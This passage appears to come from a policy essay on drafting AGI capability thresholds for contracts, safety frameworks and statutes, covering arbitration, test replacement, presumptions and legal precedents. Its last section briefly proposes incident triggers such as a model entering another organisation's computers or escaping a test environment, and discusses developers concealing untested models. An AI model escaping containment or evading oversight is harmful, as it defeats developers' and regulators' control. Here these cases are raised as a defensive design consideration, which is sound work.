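7. Decider. Three arbitrators chosen under Schedule C decide every dispute, including this clause's meaning, within 90 days. A late award remains valid.
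8. Interim. Meanwhile, Developer pays the $50 million into escrow and applies the Schedule D security measures.
9. Replacement. If the publisher withdraws the test, or the arbitrators find it unreliable, they choose the closest substitute and an equivalent score. Until then, paragraph 2 applies without a score.
10. Long stop. Any unpaid sum falls due on 31 December 2031.

The definition counts hours of listed work, so nobody has to decide what "most" work means across an economy. "Supervision" remains vague, but arbitrators can hear evidence about how much help junior engineers get.

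The gap between 40 and 60 percent keeps a lucky run from determining the result. If the 400 tasks are independent, a system with a true pass rate of 55 percent will score 60 percent or higher in about 2 percent of runs.

The words "without limitation" in paragraph 6 guard against the familiar reading in which a list of examples narrows the general term it illustrates. Scott and Triantis describe a Missouri lease that let the landlord end the tenancy "for good cause", followed by examples such as unpaid rent and damage to the property. The court held that keeping a dog was not good cause because it was too unlike the examples. If paragraph 6 left out "without limitation", a developer could argue that it did not cover some new method of avoidance because the method was too unlike delaying or dividing a model.

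The long-stop date makes avoidance less profitable. If the AI crosses the threshold at the end of 2028, a developer that avoids paying for three years still has to pay in 2031. At an 8 percent yearly cost of capital, it gains about $10 million (50 − 50 ÷ 1.08³) instead of $50 million. But the developer must eventually pay even if its AI never reaches the threshold, so it would want more money or better terms at the start.

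### Three disputes

The table gives the likely winner of three invented disputes under each design.

| Dispute | Proxy alone | Definition alone | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scores 52 percent on one setup and 68 percent on another | Developer, probably | Open | Investor, probably |
| The publisher withdraws the test | Developer | Open, on other evidence | Open at first, then the new test decides who has the burden |
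| The strongest model stays internal and untested | Developer | Developer, unless disclosure proves the investor's case | Investor, unless the developer has the model tested and wins |

In the dispute over setups, the model scores 52 percent with the publisher's standard setup and 68 percent with one that the developer sells to customers, which lets the model remember more of its earlier work. If the threshold uses the proxy alone, the investor has to prove that "scores 60 percent" includes scores from the second setup, because it is the one suing for payment. As with ARC-AGI-3, the phrase more naturally refers to the standard setup unless the publisher reports both scores as official.

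If the definition stood alone, both scores would only be evidence. The investor would argue that human engineers also remember yesterday's work, so the higher score better reflects the real job. The developer would respond with records of projects the model failed to finish.

Under the combined clause, the 68 percent result counts because the developer sells that setup. The developer now has to prove that its model passes short tasks but cannot do most of the listed work. The developer could also argue that the memory feature was an experiment, and that a trial with a few customers was not a sale.

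Next, suppose that in 2029 the publisher withdraws the test because the answers have leaked. Scott and Triantis describe a similar gap in *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975). An airline had agreed to buy jet fuel at a price that followed a published figure for crude oil. After the oil crisis, government regulation stopped the figure from tracking the market, and the court declined to choose a replacement. The Delaware Supreme Court was also reluctant to fill the gap in the Auris contract. The investor would therefore probably lose under the proxy alone. Scott and Triantis suggest naming a specific measure and adding words such as "any other appropriate index" so that the decider can choose a replacement.

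Lenders developed a more detailed solution for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that they knew would end. ARRC (2020), a committee that recommended replacement wording for American loans, calls the event that moves a loan to a new rate a "trigger event". According to LSTA, the loan market's trade association, the wording also includes a ranked list of replacement rates, an adjustment to limit how much value shifts between lender and borrower, and a power to make other changes that the new rate requires. A loan can leave LIBOR while the rate is still published, if it is announced to be "no longer representative". An AI contract likewise needs a way to replace a test that is still available but on which every model scores 98 percent.

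The arbitrators can adjust the pass mark by running both tests on saved copies of older models. Suppose one model scores 50 percent on the old test and 38 percent on the new one, and another scores 70 and 52. A score of 60 on the old test then corresponds to about 45 on the new one. The parties could still argue that the new test measures different skills. Until the arbitrators choose, the investor can rely on other evidence, as it could under the definition alone.

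In the last dispute, the developer sells a model that scores 45 percent and uses a much stronger, untested one to write its own software. Under the proxy alone, the stronger model has no score, so no payment is due. A Delaware judge would probably ask why the investor had not negotiated a duty to test.

Under the definition alone, "its AI" probably includes the internal model, but the investor has to find out that the model exists and get records of what it does. The investor may have to sue before knowing whether its claim is good.

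The combined clause covers unreleased models and sets dates for testing them. If the developer doesn't submit its strongest model, the arbitrators presume that the model meets the threshold. Scott and Triantis report an economic argument for this presumption, which is that a party's failure to produce evidence is more revealing when that party would certainly have the evidence if it existed. The developer could still argue that the model was only half trained in July.

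But outsiders can't invoke the presumption if they don't know the model exists. Schedule B could require a senior officer to certify twice a year that the tested model was the developer's strongest. A knowingly false certificate would expose the developer to a fraud claim.

### Changes for a safety framework or a statute

A safety framework has no investor to enforce it, so the developer should name an outside reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusions. The framework should require safeguards as soon as a test creates the presumption, and keep them in place until the reviewer accepts evidence that the model is below the threshold. The cost rule supports applying safeguards first, since a missed danger usually does far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. The long-stop date could become the deadline for applying the safeguards to the developer's leading models, even if the tests remain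 inconclusive.

The consequences of crossing a threshold need precise wording too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 75 percent for its written description of deployment safeguards, but zero for numerical targets for security controls. It also criticises the promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk as too vague. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey in which only eight of twelve safety policies contained conditions for halting development. A developer could also promise not to apply a looser definition to any model already in training, so that it cannot move the threshold after seeing early results.

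Legislators have more reason to use rules, because a statute applies to many developers, and each has to work out whether it is covered. Legislators also often have to act before anyone knows what a model can do, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats a threshold as a compromise between the concept that deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A statute could use a proxy such as compute to decide who must test and report, and a capability definition to decide who needs the strictest safeguards.

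Brundage and colleagues want any legal definition of frontier AI that triggers audits to be open to change. They also suggest separate thresholds for specialised systems, which may be dangerous in one field even if they score poorly on general tests. A legislature can allow for both by expressly authorising an agency to replace tests and add categories. The agency would take the arbitrators' place, and courts could review its decisions. The statute could set a minimum and leave developers free to adopt stricter thresholds, as Anterola and colleagues propose. If crossing the threshold without a licence were a crime, American prosecutors would have to prove the crossing beyond reasonable doubt, and a presumption could not relieve them of that burden.

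### Objections to the combined design

A ten-paragraph clause gives lawyers more to dispute than a single test score does. The investor and the developer could argue about the best setup, the developer's motives and the choice of a substitute test. For a $200,000 contract, a score and a date would be enough. For a large contract, the extra paragraphs matter less often than their number suggests, because a score of 75 or 20 percent will settle many cases. Thomas would accept the extra cost of precision for terms central to what the parties want from the deal, which suggests spending most of the drafting budget on the definition and the test.

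People may also stop treating the presumption as rebuttable. Accountants had this problem with a rule of thumb that errors under 5 percent were too small to matter. In guidance printed in the Federal Register (1999), staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission reminded companies that they could not rely exclusively on that or any other percentage. Drafters can reduce the risk by listing evidence that would rebut the presumption, such as a month of failed projects, and by requiring written reasons.

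The cost of rebutting a presumption can also make it conclusive in practice. Scott and Triantis give an example in which an agent gains $5 by keeping a promise but must spend $10 to prove that she kept it, so she does better by breaking it. Likewise, a developer that must spend $3 million on a rebuttal to save $2 million will pay without arguing, even when the presumption is wrong. Letting a successful party recover its costs helps. If a rebuttal would still cost more than it saves, the parties should choose the score as carefully as if it were final.

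The objection about captured panels is the hardest to answer. Scott and Triantis think architects have a reason to be fair, because an architect known for favouring one side will get less work. But a large developer may appoint arbitrators many times, while an investor may do so only once, so an arbitrator who wants future work has a reason to please the developer. The safeguards suggested for an AGI panel, such as an outside appointing body and fixed fees, would weaken this incentive but not remove it.

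### Dates, money and incidents

Drafters can avoid the measurement problem by leaving capability out of the contract. Microsoft and OpenAI did this when they replaced the AGI clause with fixed dates and a cap on payments. Dates are easy to apply, but they don't protect the parties against unexpected advances in AI. If a licence runs through 2032 and AI can replace most engineers by 2028, the licensor is still bound by a price that both sides set for a much weaker product.

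Financial stakes adjust better to changes in capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now profits mainly as a major OpenAI shareholder. If OpenAI's models improve, its shares may become more valuable without anyone having to define AGI. But share prices also respond to interest rates, lawsuits and competitors, and they cannot reflect an internal model that investors don't know about.

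Thresholds based on payments or dates suit companies that only want to divide profits or plan ahead. They are poor triggers for safeguards, because a model may be able to attack hospitals long before it earns much money or a review date arrives.

Incidents bear more directly on safety. A framework could require a developer to stop training when one of its models enters another organisation's computers without permission. Investigators can usually prove such an intrusion from computer logs, whatever the model's general ability.

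The disadvantage of waiting for an incident is that someone may already have been harmed. A dangerous model may also go months without an incident because its developer is careful or lucky. And if every reported incident stops training, the developer has a reason not to look for incidents. Drafters can reduce these problems by counting harmless escapes from test environments as incidents, and by attaching heavier consequences to concealment than to prompt reporting. An incident can also create a presumption within the combined design, so a model that breaks out of its test environment gets strict safeguards even if it scored 35 percent the week before.
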